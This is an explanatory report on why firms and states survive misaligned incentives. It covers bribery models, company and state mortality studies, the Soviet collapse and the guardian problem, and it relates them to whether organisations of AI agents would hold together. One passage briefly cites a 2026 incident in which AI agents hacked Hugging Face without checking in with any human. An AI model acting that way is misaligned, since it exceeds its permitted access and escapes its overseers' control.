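# Why human institutions survive misaligned incentives, and what part social instincts play

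## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

An institution, such as a firm, a court, a tax office or a state, is a lasting set of rules and roles together with the people who fill those roles. Nearly every institution rewards its members for something slightly different from its purpose, yet few collapse from within. Economists have mostly explained this by rules, penalties and competition. Others point to culture, or to inborn social motives that make people care what others think of them. Some writers on AI safety have recently taken up the question because the answer bears on whether an organisation of AI systems would hold together as human ones do.

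A purchasing clerk, for example, is hired to buy supplies for his employer at a good price. A supplier offers him a kickback, a secret payment in return for the order, of 50,000 dollars, which he keeps even if he is convicted. A conviction would lose him 400,000 dollars in total, including the fine and his future salary. If the chance of conviction is 5 percent, his expected loss is 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000 dollars, so the bribe is worth 30,000 dollars to him net. In general, a bribe *b* pays whenever it exceeds *pL*, where *p* is the chance of conviction and *L* is the loss if convicted. For this clerk, it pays at any chance below 50,000 / 400,000, or 12.5 percent.

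The calculation assumes that the clerk is indifferent to risk and cares only about money. If he feared ruin, his threshold would be somewhere below 12.5 percent. But at a 1 percent chance, the expected loss is only 4,000 dollars, and caution seems a weak reason to turn down 50,000.

Most clerks in that position still do not look for bribes. This is a judgement from everyday experience, not a measured rate, and the share surely varies a good deal between countries and offices. A clerk who cared only about money would sound out suppliers, learn the auditor's habits, and reconsider whether a bribe was worth the risk every time the odds changed. The fact that most clerks never begin this search needs explaining more than their refusal of bribes does.

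### Incentives, free-riding and norms

The clerk has a misaligned incentive: he gains by doing something other than what serves the institution's purpose. Economists study such cases as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about how it went. (In this usage the agent is a person; the word has nothing to do with software.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled the relation in a form that covers most real jobs, which involve several kinds of work. The agent divides his effort *t* among several tasks, at a personal cost *C(t)*, and the effort brings the principal a benefit *B(t)*. She does not see the effort, only a set of signals *x* = *μ(t)* + *ε*, where *μ(t)* depends on effort and *ε* is random error. In the simplest contract, she pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. The signals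 may not include the benefit itself. If *B* equaled −*C*, the two would share one objective, because the agent would most like doing whatever helped the principal, and she could pay him a flat wage and leave him alone, but otherwise she has to find something to measure.

She usually measures a stand-in for what she wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils on what the tests covered and neglect the rest, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers went further and cheated. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her class the answers to a statewide test to raise her own rating. Piece rates in factories can similarly raise output while lowering its quality or damaging the machines.

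Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract in such cases can be a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the less the employer should pay for the other parts that compete with it for the worker's attention. They offered this as an answer to the old puzzle of why pay inside firms depends so little on results. But it makes the clerk's behavior more puzzling, because a flat salary gives him no financial reason to be honest that would match a bribe, and little financial reason to haggle hard with suppliers.

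Suppose the clerk is one of 200 who share the company's profits equally, and a colleague notices the kickback. If she reports it and saves the company $50,000, her share is $250, but she also faces an awkward investigation and makes an enemy at work. Her self-interest favors keeping quiet and hoping that somebody else speaks up. This is free-riding, which means taking the benefit of a common effort without contributing to it. It matters because most rules depend on people who report and testify, and each of them could leave the job to the others.

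A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect each other to follow and disapprove of breaking. A staff handbook may say "We don't take money from suppliers", but that rule is a norm only if the clerks would think less of a colleague who broke it. Some people follow norms because they have worked out that it benefits them. In this report, a norm-follower is someone who follows norms and helps to enforce them without first working that out. If the clerk and his colleague are both norm-followers, he does not look for bribes and she reports the ones she sees, and neither of them weighs the 30,000 dollars or the 250.

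Social instincts are inborn drives that make a person care about other people's feelings and opinions for their own sake. Fear of dismissal does not count as one, since a person with no feeling for others can also fear dismissal. Discomfort at what a respected colleague would think, when she will never find out, counts only if it comes from an inborn drive. Even strong discomfort can be learned entirely at home and at work, in which case it is evidence for the role of culture.

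### Collapse, waste and harm

People mean different things when they say an institution has failed. In this report, collapse means that an institution stops performing its basic function, as when a tax office no longer collects taxes or a court no longer settles cases. Waste means that the institution still does its work, but at a higher cost or lower quality than it could. An institution can also run smoothly while pursuing a harmful goal.

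The company with 200 clerks shows how the first two connect. Suppose it makes 8 million dollars a year in profit, and that a supplier who pays a kickback recovers at least that sum in the price. If four clerks take one kickback each, the company loses 200,000 dollars a year, which barely reduces its profit. If all 200 do the same, it loses 10 million and is no longer profitable. The incentive is the same in both cases, but the number of people who act on it differs. Explaining why the company survives therefore requires explaining what keeps that number low, but not why it is above zero.

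Some of the waste may even be worth tolerating. In the economic analysis of law-breaking that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), both crime and fighting it are costly to society. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises the argument that there is therefore an optimal amount of crime, at which the total loss is smallest. If the company would have to spend 300,000 dollars a year on auditors to stop kickbacks worth 200,000, it is better off tolerating the kickbacks. Widespread petty cheating is thus weak evidence that an institution is close to collapse.

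Harmful success is different again, because nothing inside the organisation has broken down. A tobacco company that spreads misinformation about smoking may have honest clerks, diligent accountants and healthy finances, and a secret police force can be highly disciplined. The loyalty of their members is part of what makes such organisations dangerous. So if social instincts do hold institutions together, they hold harmful ones together as well.

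### The claim about macroagents

The question in its present form comes from two August 2026 posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. Simon Skade, a former alignment researcher, wrote them under the name Towards_Keeperhood. (The second post links to a January 2026 essay by Skade, on what values an AI may learn, as its author's own work.) He wanted one concept to cover teams, companies, countries, markets, the scientific community and groups of AI programs working together, and he called it a macroagent, meaning an optimisation process whose parts are agents. An optimisation process is, roughly, anything that steers events towards some target.

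He describes a macroagent by three components. The first is its memory, the information its members share because they belong to it. The second is its mechanisms, the structures and rules that govern how members deal with one another, along with how those rules are enforced. The third is its agentic subsystems, the members themselves, which may be individuals or groups such as departments. In a car manufacturer, the memory includproduct designs, financial records and customer data. The mechanisms include reporting lines, hiring and firing, and budget allocation, and the subsystems are its departments, teams and employees. He compares memory to a database and mechanisms to program code. Neither has to be formal. A person's reputation can be part of the memory, and cultural expectations count as mechanisms.

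An institution's goal need not be a blend of what its members want. On his account, companies often pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of their employees would have, which is one way an institution can end up pursuing harm smoothly.

Incentives are misaligned when the people who do the work do not benefit in proportion to how well it fulfils its purpose. Skade gives two reasons why such incentives are hard to remove. The first is that some work is hard to measure. People do it carelessly if it isn't graded, but if it is graded by a proxy, they work to improve the proxy. The second is that bad incentives often form an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. For instance, researchers usually do better by trying something new than by repeating an important experiment to check it. A young scientist who devotes herself to checking while everyone else keeps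 the old standards mostly harms her own career.

Skade writes in a parenthesis that, despite these problems, human macroagents mostly avoid collapse because of human social instincts. Elsewhere in the same post, he writes that these instincts keep people from being sociopathic. He contrasts people with AI language models, citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. In an interview quoted in *Fragments* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein remarked that the agents never checked in with a human.

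He offers no evidence for this claim and considers no alternative, because the passage is about training AI systems, where he worries that rewards will favour whatever behaves most ruthlessly. Steven Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) had already defended the claim more fully, basing it on a hypothesised brain signal called Approval Reward. Skade had commented on a draft of that piece.

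In the posts, he defines incentives to include inner motivation as well as outside rewards and penalties. On that definition, a clerk who would be ashamed to take the bribe may have no misaligned incentive at all, and the claim comes close to meaning that people behave well when they want to. To keep the claim testable, this report uses "misaligned incentive" to refer only to outside rewards and penalties. He also grants in a footnote that most people, including honourable ones, probably try less hard at tasks that carry no personal consequences, and that this helps more sociopathic people to reach the higher ranks. So he claims that social instincts prevent collapse, but not that they prevent waste or work equally well at every level of an organisation.

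The claim also attributes stability to an institution's members rather than its mechanisms, which is why it matters for an AI macroagent, one whose basic members are AI systems. A company could replace the 200 clerks in its purchasing department with AI agents and keep every record, rule and reporting line. If the rules had kept the department honest, it should stay about as honest as before. But if the clerks' instincts had kept it honest, the department would have lost its main support without any visible change to the organisation chart.

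### The rival explanations

At least four other things could keep the clerk honest, or keep his dishonesty from mattering.

Enforcement may make honesty more profitable than cheating. Becker starts from the observation that obedience to law is "not taken for granted", and that governments and private parties spend resources to prevent offences and catch offenders. On this view, the company can deter the clerk by raising the chance of conviction above 12.5 percent, or by holding it at 5 percent and raising the clerk's loss above a million dollars. The weak point is the guardian problem, the question of who makes the enforcers obey the rules. An auditor who discovers the kickback could sell her silence to the clerk for up to 400,000 dollars, and so could a second auditor hired to watch the first.

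Competition selects among whole organisations. Companies with too many corrupt clerks lose money and close, and others take over their customers, so the companies we see at any given time are mostly survivors. Inside a company, managers can dismiss people who do damage and hire others. No member has to be good for this to work. But this explanation implies that individual firms fail rather often while the economy goes on, and it tells us less about courts and tax offices, which seldom face a competitor.

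A third possibility is that the clerk learned his honesty. He grew up among people who despised bribe-takers, and his first employer drilled the rule into him. In this explanation, as in the instinct account, he is sincere and doesn't calculate whether honesty benefits him. The two explanations differ on where his sincerity comes from, and so on how much of it to expect in a society with other habits. They can also overlap, since people may be born wanting approval but learn from their culture what earns it.

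Finally, the clerk may not be able to do much harm, since he can overpay for paper but cannot sell the factory. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason for employers to set such limits. An employer can steer a worker by rewarding the task she wants done or by restricting what else he can do, and she should rely more on restrictions where performance is hard to measure. They predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do private business in office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Such limits work well enough against a single bad clerk but less well against clerks who act together, and somebody has to hold the power to set the limits.

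Several of these explanations can be true at once, and in most real offices they probably are. They lead to different predictions when one restraint is removed and the others remain. Suppose the company dismisses its auditors and everyone knows it. If fear of conviction held the clerks back, kickbacks should spread as fast as suppliers can offer them. If the clerks are norm-followers, whether by instinct or upbringing, most of them should keep buying paper at a fair price, at least for a while.

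## How often institutions fail, and how they fail

All of these explanations assume that institutions usually survive their bad incentives, and that needs checking first. Publicly traded companies and pre-modern states have left some of the best-dated records. Both end more often than one might expect, but many of the endings researchers have counted are not collapses.

### Companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America between 1950 and 2009, including some foreign firms with American listings. Their data came from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales there and dead in the year it stopped reporting them.

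Daepp and colleagues used survival analysis, a method common in medicine. It estimates the hazard rate *λ*, roughly the chance that a company still alive today will die within a year. If *λ* is constant, the share of a group still alive after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and half the group has gone after (ln 2)/*λ* years, however old the companies were at the start. Nobody knows how long the companies still alive in 2009 will last, but leaving them out makes companies look shorter-lived than they are. Without them, the estimated half-life was 7.0 years. With them, the estimates ran from 10.5 to 11.9 years, depending on the statistical technique. The longest corresponds to a *λ* of 0.058, which means that a little under 6 percent of companies disappear each year.

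The death rate of 0.058 a year overstates how often companies fail, because mergers and acquisitions made up 45.1 percent of the deaths, and a company that merges often carries on its work under another owner. Bankruptcy accounted for only 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Together they are 8 percent of deaths, or about one company in 200 each year. A further 43.2 percent of deaths fall under "other" or "unlisted", and some of those must be failures too. If all of them were, the failure rate would be about 3 percent a year.

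Neither figure is a firm limit. A takeover can rescue a company about to fail, and a bankrupt company can keep trading under court protection. Bankruptcy also doesn't imply misconduct, since a company with honest staff can still lose its customers to a better product. The share of companies that their own members destroy is therefore probably well below the share that fail, but Daepp and colleagues' categories give no way to calculate it.

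Daepp and colleagues also tested whether companies grow more fragile with age. Some theorists had expected this, arguing that old firms accumulate rules and stagnant relationships that make change difficult. Misaligned incentives would produce much the same pattern if they weakened companies slowly. The study found a roughly constant risk of death at every age and in every sector, and the result held for mergers and for other deaths taken separately. This is only weak evidence against slow decline, because the study measured age from a company's first appearance in the database, and many companies had already survived their riskiest years by then.

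### States

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied the same method to pre-modern states and found a different pattern, in which the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the study covered 324 states and contrasts them with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few states lasted far longer than usual.

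*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) drew mainly on MOROS, a dataset of state lifespans, and reported a similar result from a second database, Seshat, with 291 polities. An earlier study of only 42 empires found no effect of age. If the average state lasts about 200 years, roughly one in 200 ends each year. That happens to match the lower figure for companies, but the two rates measure different things.

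*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) dates the end of a state to roughly when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. That change may be a full collapse of its political and economic institutions, but it may also be Rome's passage from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. In cases like the last two, officials may have gone on collecting taxes throughout. Kemp marked the coups and dynastic changes but had not yet separated true collapses from the replacement of one elite by another, or recorded what caused each ending.

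Kemp and his co-authors report that the ageing pattern remained when they left dynasties out, so counting new dynasties as deaths does not by itself produce it. They wrote this in a BBC article, which shekinahcancook (2024) reposted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*. They suspect several causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. The last two could well involve misaligned incentives, but the survival data are not a test of any of the causes.

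It is also hard to say how many states fell from within. Tim Kohler, who also co-wrote the study, told Washington State University that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they set off a collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a figure from a simulation, in which 30 percent of states collapse internally once their elites outnumber the positions available to them, and growing neighbours annex the rest. All the largest simulated empires fall from within, partly because few remaining rivals could conquer them. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and a surplus of elites is a different problem from officials taking kickbacks.

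### Why survivors are misleading

Everyday experience makes institutions look sturdier than they are. Suppose ten new firms open in a town every year, and five of them last two years while the other five last fifty. After fifty years, the town will have about 10 short-lived firms and 250 long-lived ones open. A visitor would conclude that 96 percent of the town's firms are durable, although half of the firms founded there close within two years.

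Databases can have the same defect. In the Compustat data, almost no company dies before 1975, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. Daepp and colleagues took this as a sign that short-lived companies were missing from the early records. When they repeated the analysis on the years from 1975 onwards, their half-life estimates changed by less than two years. The problem is more basic for states, because the ones readers know best still exist and so have no completed lifespan. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) notes that Scheffer's team left out the most recent states partly for this reason and partly because modern states work so differently.

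*On the Mortality of Companies* followed the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London exchange, and found that 53 of the original 1984 members had gone by 2021, again counting takeovers as deaths. Their lifetimes ranged from 13 years for an oil company to 259 for a brewery. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly the world's oldest company, dated from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a constant hazard of about 0.1 a year, some 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach 100 years and none would reach 200. Several companies have passed 200, so a few firms must be much safer than the average.

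Looking only at survivors makes institutions seem more stable than they are, while counting every merger or coup as the end of an institution makes them seem more fragile. The claim that few institutions collapse holds up reasonably well over a single year, at least among large companies and established states, but much less well over a century.

### The Soviet collapse as a bank run

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 without a foreign invasion. In *Stealing the State*, the political scientist Steven Solnick puts much of the blame on its own officials. He studied the Communist Youth League, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription. He analyzed each as a chain of principals and agents, much as an economist would analyze a firm.

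In Solnick's account, controls over Soviet bureaucrats were already weak when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Officials had considerable freedom in how they carried out orders, but they still worked inside the hierarchy and did not openly claim its property. Gorbachev's reforms loosened the hierarchy further, and officials began to seize the assets they were supposed to manage. Once some had done so without punishment, the others had reason to hurry, and Solnick compares the result to a colossal bank run. By the end, officials no longer obeyed the centre's orders.

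A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can repay only a few customers at once. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw has reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound before the run began. A government's authority has a similar weakness, because the government can punish a few disobedient officials but never all of them.

The clerk's chance of conviction was fixed, but in a run it falls as more people steal. Suppose 1,000 officials each control property that they could sell for 100,000 roubles, and staying loyal is worth 40,000 to each in pay and prospects. Prosecutors can convict 20 people a year, and a conviction costs an official 600,000 roubles, though he keeps what he took. If *m* officials steal, where *m* is at least 20, each faces a 20/*m* chance of conviction, so theft brings him 100,000 − 12,000,000/*m* roubles on average. With 100 thieves that is a loss of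 20,000, and nobody gains by joining them. The tipping point is 200 thieves, when theft is worth the same 40,000 as loyalty. If 400 steal, each gains 70,000 on average.

The penalty and the number of prosecutors are the same in both cases, and only the officials' expectations of each other differ. The tipping point also falls as the state weakens. If a loyal career is worth only 10,000 roubles because nobody is sure that the ministry will exist next year, 134 thieves are enough to make theft the better choice.

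In this example, norm-followers can prevent a run even if not every official is one. If 850 of the 1,000 officials would never steal, whatever the others did, at most 150 would steal, and the run would not start while loyalty was worth 40,000. An institution might survive with a substantial minority of opportunists, then fail quickly after a modest change in their number or in the value of a career.

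Such a state can look strong until shortly before it falls. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modeled mathematically how factions choose between accepting the political order and a costly rebellion. In their model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can bring sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. A state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to fit, so they checked how far the results depended on their assumptions. Their work shows that sudden collapse is possible, but not how common it is.

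The Soviet case is hard to explain by social instincts alone. The officials who took their organisations' property around 1990 presumably had the same inborn drives as in 1980, when most of them did not take it. Social instincts could still plausibly have contributed to the change, because people want the approval of those around them, and by 1990 colleagues may have admired a man who had got hold of a building or a bank account. If so, the instincts protect an institution only while its members admire people who serve it, and could speed up the rush to take its property once that admiration is gone.

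### Other explanations of the Soviet breakdown

Economic failure, the most familiar explanation for the Soviet collapse, may well explain why Soviet leaders wanted reform. It explains less well why officials stopped obeying them, because plenty of governments have presided over poor economies for decades and kept control of their staff. Unger and Cui's *China in the Russian Mirror* describes the common version of this explanation, in which the Soviet Union chose a command economy, the choice failed, and the country had to go back and choose a market economy instead.

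The economist Bryan Caplan argues that party members lost faith in communism because people in freer societies were obviously "richer and happier". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) reports his argument in its review of why past governments proved unstable. Caplan also considers succession, the handover of power from one leader to the next, by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. On this view, the leaders' beliefs changed before lower officials took the state's assets.

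In *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse*, Tooze argues that the shifting balance between interest groups and political factions spared China the shock therapy that brought down the Soviet Union. Shock therapy usually means an abrupt switch to market prices and private ownership. Russia freed most of its prices only in January 1992, days after the Union had dissolved, so in that narrow sense the policy explains the hardship of the following years better than the collapse itself.

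These accounts mostly fit with Solnick's. A failing economy and a loss of faith would both lower the value of a loyal career, which in the example above means fewer thieves are needed to start a run. The comparison with China is a harder test for all of them. In his article *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, Solnick asks why modest decentralisation destroyed the Soviet hierarchies when more far-reaching decentralisation left the Chinese ones intact. So loosening control can't be enough by itself to destroy a hierarchy. If the bank-run account is right, Chinese officials must have still expected that Beijing could punish them, or that loyalty would be rewarded. But the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which of these mattered, or whether something else did.

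### Rules without the behavior behind them

Russia's privatization shows how little formal rules may achieve when people do not act as the rules assume. Ludwig von Mises, an economist and critic of socialism, had mocked attempts to imitate markets while the state kept the property, comparing them to children playing at trains. President Boris Yeltsin's government did transfer state property to private owners. According to the magazine Reason (1998), a common view at the time was that it hardly mattered who those owners were. The reasoning was that workers, former party officials or the old factory directors would all want to raise the value of what they owned. If they could not run a factory well, they would hire managers or sell it to someone who could.

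That reasoning assumes that owners can expect to keep their property. Suppose a factory is worth 100 million roubles to a man who runs it properly for years, and 30 million if he sells off the machinery this month. If he thinks he has a 50 percent chance of keeping it, running it is worth 50 million to him, and he invests. If officials and judges can be bribed and he puts his chance at 20 percent, running it is worth only 20 million, and he sells the machinery. The property law is the same in both cases, but he expects other people to behave differently, including those who are supposed to enforce it.

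In *After the Big Bang*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) used a formal model to explain why the new owners might not demand honest courts, even though they now had something to protect. Uncertainty about the law encourages owners to strip assets, and an owner who has stripped his company has reason to want the law to stay weak. A country can therefore adopt the rules of a market economy but remain stuck without the conduct that makes them work, even if nearly everyone would be better off with both.

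This shows that copying the rules is not enough, which counts against the claim that an institution's mechanisms keep it stable by themselves. It does not follow that Russians lacked a motive that people elsewhere have, since the man with the factory may be decent and simply afraid of losing it.

### Stable and harmful

Some institutions last a long time while doing great damage, and the American tobacco industry is a well-documented case. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled in a civil suit by the US government that the leading cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. During the decades of deception, the companies made their products, paid their staff and earned large profits.

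States can be harmful in a similar way. Logvinenko (2018) quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wrote in 2015 that most of the world's people still live in "rent-sharing kleptocracies run for the private benefit of the insiders". Such governments may survive partly by sharing the proceeds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some coups succeed because essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, carry them out or decline to stop them. A ruler who pays those supporters well gives them an incentive to keep the regime in place, which harms everyone else.

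The collapse of a state can benefit most of the people who lived under it. Resilience cites an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of the theoretically possible maximum. It also reports that ordinary people were sometimes more prosperous after their state collapsed. An institution's long survival therefore doesn't prove that it is aligned with its stated purpose or with the interests of the people it affects.

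### Survival and motive

The same survival curve can arise from quite different motives. Clerks in one group of companies might refuse bribes because they fear the auditor, and clerks in another because they would be ashamed. If one in 200 companies in each group goes bankrupt each year, Daepp and colleagues' method would give both groups the same half-life. A third group could have that half-life too, even if its clerks would take any bribe they were offered, because their jobs give them little to sell. Markets complicate this further, because new firms replace those that fail and customers may hardly notice.

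The timing of failures is slightly more informative. A chance of failure that stays constant as institutions age is evidence against steady decay, and a sudden collapse after years of apparent obedience suggests that people had been watching what others did. But obedience based on fear can collapse this way, and so can obedience based on a norm, since people may follow a norm only while they expect others to follow it. Historians can't easily separate fear from norms in the Soviet case, because penalties, beliefs and the value of a career all changed within a few years.

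## What rules, competition and self-interest can do on their own

Economists use models to study how institutions would work without social instincts such as shame, because historians cannot rerun events without them. They assume that every member of an institution cares only about his own gain and work out how he would behave. Such members can sustain a good deal of cooperation if they expect to deal with one another for a long time and can often tell when someone has cheated. Where self-interest is not enough, social instincts or culture would have to sustain cooperation.

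### Cooperation that pays for itself

Suppose two traders exchange goods every month, and each can send sound or shoddy goods. When both send sound goods, each earns *R*. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *T* that month, which is more than *R*. Once the two stop trusting each other, both send shoddy goods and each earns *P*, which is less than *R*. If they traded only once, a selfish trader would cheat.

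The next case is a trade that continues indefinitely. A cheated partner notices with probability *q*, and once he has noticed, he never sends sound goods again, a strategy game theorists call the grim trigger. Each trader values next month's earnings at *d* times the same earnings today, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. A low *d* can reflect impatience or doubt about the future. A perfectly patient trader who sees a 10 percent chance each month that the business will close has a *d* of 0.9.

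Because *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*), earning *R* every month from next month onwards is worth *dR*/(1 − *d*) today, and earning *P* is worth *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cheating once gains the trader *T* − *R* now but, with probability *q*, replaces the better stream with the worse one. He stays honest if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

*T* − *R* ≤ *dq*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*)

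A plan to cheat every month fails under the same condition, so a trader who would not cheat once would not cheat repeatedly either.

With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 after the breakdown, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*. At a *d* of 0.9, the partner needs to notice only about 11 percent of cheating. At 0.6 he needs to notice 67 percent, and below 0.5 even certain detection is not enough. So the less people expect a relationship to last, the more monitoring it takes to keep them honest. A Soviet official who was unsure whether his ministry would exist the next year had a lower *d* than ten years earlier.

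The clerk faced a similar calculation, since the bribe was worth taking whenever *b* exceeded *pL*. But much of the clerk's loss came from a court and a fine, which somebody has to organise. If the trader cheats, he loses only his partner's future cooperation, which the partner withdraws because he no longer gains from cooperating.

The derivation leaves out honest mistakes, such as a partner taking goods broken in transit as evidence of cheating. If he makes this mistake in 5 percent of months, the detection rate needed at a *d* of 0.9 rises from 11 to about 21 percent, because an honest trader may now lose the relationship anyway. Even two traders who never cheat would fall out after 20 months on average. They could agree to suspend trade for a few months instead of ending it, but this milder penalty would deter cheating less.

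A different problem arises when both traders know which exchange will be their last. If it is in December, neither has a reason to be honest that month. Honesty in November then can't secure honest treatment in December, so neither has a reason to be honest in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Institutions partly avoid this problem because they outlast their members' careers, although a clerk about to retire still has little future work to lose by cheating.

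In a group of 200, ending all cooperation because of one thief would punish 199 people who did nothing wrong. The members need a way to penalise the thief alone, so somebody has to identify him and act against him.

### The same logic protects bad arrangements

The same condition applies to dishonest cooperation. Suppose the clerks in a purchasing department run a kickback ring. A clerk earns 3 a month by staying in it, 5 in the month he reports the others for a reward, and 1 a month after that if they find out who talked and shut him out. These payoffs are the same as the traders', so patience and good information help the ring just as much, and it survives at the same values of *d* and *q*.

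Mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, however patient the traders are, because a trader who expects shoddy goods gains nothing by sending sound ones. More generally, according to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who can observe each other can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on them. These outcomes include efficient firms, lazy firms and protection rackets.

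Self-interest can therefore explain why an arrangement persists much better than it can explain why people have that arrangement and not another. A clerk who joins an honest office and one who joins a corrupt office may be equally selfish and may both be acting sensibly, but they expect different things of their colleagues. Those expectations must have a source, such as history, leadership or a shared culture. A theorist who relies on repeated games still needs one of these to explain why so many institutions settled on a tolerable equilibrium.

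### Who guards the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) examined what happens when the people who enforce the rules are selfish too in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

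Hurwicz disagreed with economists who had argued that a well-designed institution needs no guardians. Their argument relied on the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only his own strategy, but it considered only the moves that the rules allow. A chess player with no good legal move can still pocket a piece while his opponent looks away. Hurwicz called the game that includes illegal moves the "true game", and said that enforcement succeeds when its illegal strategies are less attractive than its legal ones. He added that obeying the law may put even a normally law-abiding person at a disadvantage when everyone else breaks it.

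Hurwicz gave several ways to stop the endless series of guards who need guards of their own. One is a physical barrier that works unattended, such as spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. Another is to rely on officials he called intervenors, whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to restrain those below them. He thought such people exist but are rare, and said that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them.

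Hurwicz's other solutions don't rely on ethics. Voters can dismiss the supervisors of a corrupt agency, which gives the supervisors a reason to watch their staff. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one case he described, agency staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Senior judicial officials then ran a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt staff. Doing so advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought self-interest was a reasonable explanation for their conduct.

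These solutions are weaker than they look. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely selfish voter has little reason to study an official's record, and Hurwicz's "aroused public" seems to be moved by anger at corruption as well as by calculation. The ambitious prosecutors also needed someone who would promote them for a successful sting. If promotions had gone to officials who shared their bribes, the same ambition would have kept the prosecutors quiet.

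Hurwicz also imagined a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. This avoids an infinite series of guards, but he assumed that watching makes the guards truthful. Selfish guards could steal the treasure together. If they split 90,000 dollars equally, each gets 30,000, and a reward of 50,000 for reporting the theft would turn each of them against the others. If the treasure is worth 300,000, each gets 100,000, which is more than the reward. With seven guards, each would get less than 43,000, so the reward would work again. Selfish guards can thus restrain each other when many of them must agree and the prize is small, if the owner can be relied on to pay the reward.

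Hurwicz concluded that whether a rule can be enforced successfully depends on its goal and on what the population wants. His example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which he said nobody ever enforced effectively.

### Turning a weak incentive into a stronger one

A more recent reply to the guardian problem is that it may be easier to get guards to cooperate than the people they watch. In rural Japan, villagers could easily take too much from communal forests unseen, so the villages hired monitors, called detectives, to catch and fine offenders. A detective who took bribes or imposed unfair fines was much more likely to be found out and lose his good name than a villager who took too much.

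*The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) models this arrangement mathematically. Long-lived people meet a series of strangers. In some rounds, a stranger decides whether to trust a person. A trusted person gains *r*, then either keeps faith, giving up *c*, or cheats. In other rounds, people decide whether to contribute to an institution that strengthens the incentive to be honest. In return, contributors get only a better reputation, which may persuade the next stranger to trust them.

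In the simplest case, cooperating means giving up *c* now for a possible later benefit *r*. Someone sees the person cooperate with probability *o*, and the next round brings a stranger with probability *s*. A person therefore cooperates only if the weight they place on the future, *d*, is at least *c*/(*osr*). Lie-Panis and colleagues call this ratio the difficulty of cooperation. In their main example, *o* is 0.25, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 2, so the difficulty is 4*c*. If *c* is 0.5, the difficulty is 2, and because *d* is always below 1, nobody cooperates, however patient they are.

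Contributing to the institution costs a third as much as keeping faith and is three times as visible, so its difficulty is a ninth as great, about 0.22. Most reasonably patient people would contribute. If nearly everyone does, and the institution turns each unit it receives into three units of incentives, split equally between fining cheats and watching for them, the threshold for keeping faith falls from 2 to about 0.4 under the model's formulas. If the institution produced only a third of a unit, the threshold would stay above 1.5 and everyone would still cheat.

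Lie-Panis and colleagues compare this to a pulley, which lets a person lift a load too heavy to lift directly. This arrangement answers part of the guardian problem, because the guardians can be as selfish as everyone else. But the guardians in the model can only do their duty or neglect it, and can't use their position for gain. Lie-Panis and colleagues suggest adding that possibility in later work. The auditor who could sell her silence for up to 400,000 dollars is in a worse position than the Japanese detective, because by staying honest she gives up far more than the effort her job ordinarily takes. If the bribe is large enough, guarding is no longer the easy problem and the pulley gives no advantage.

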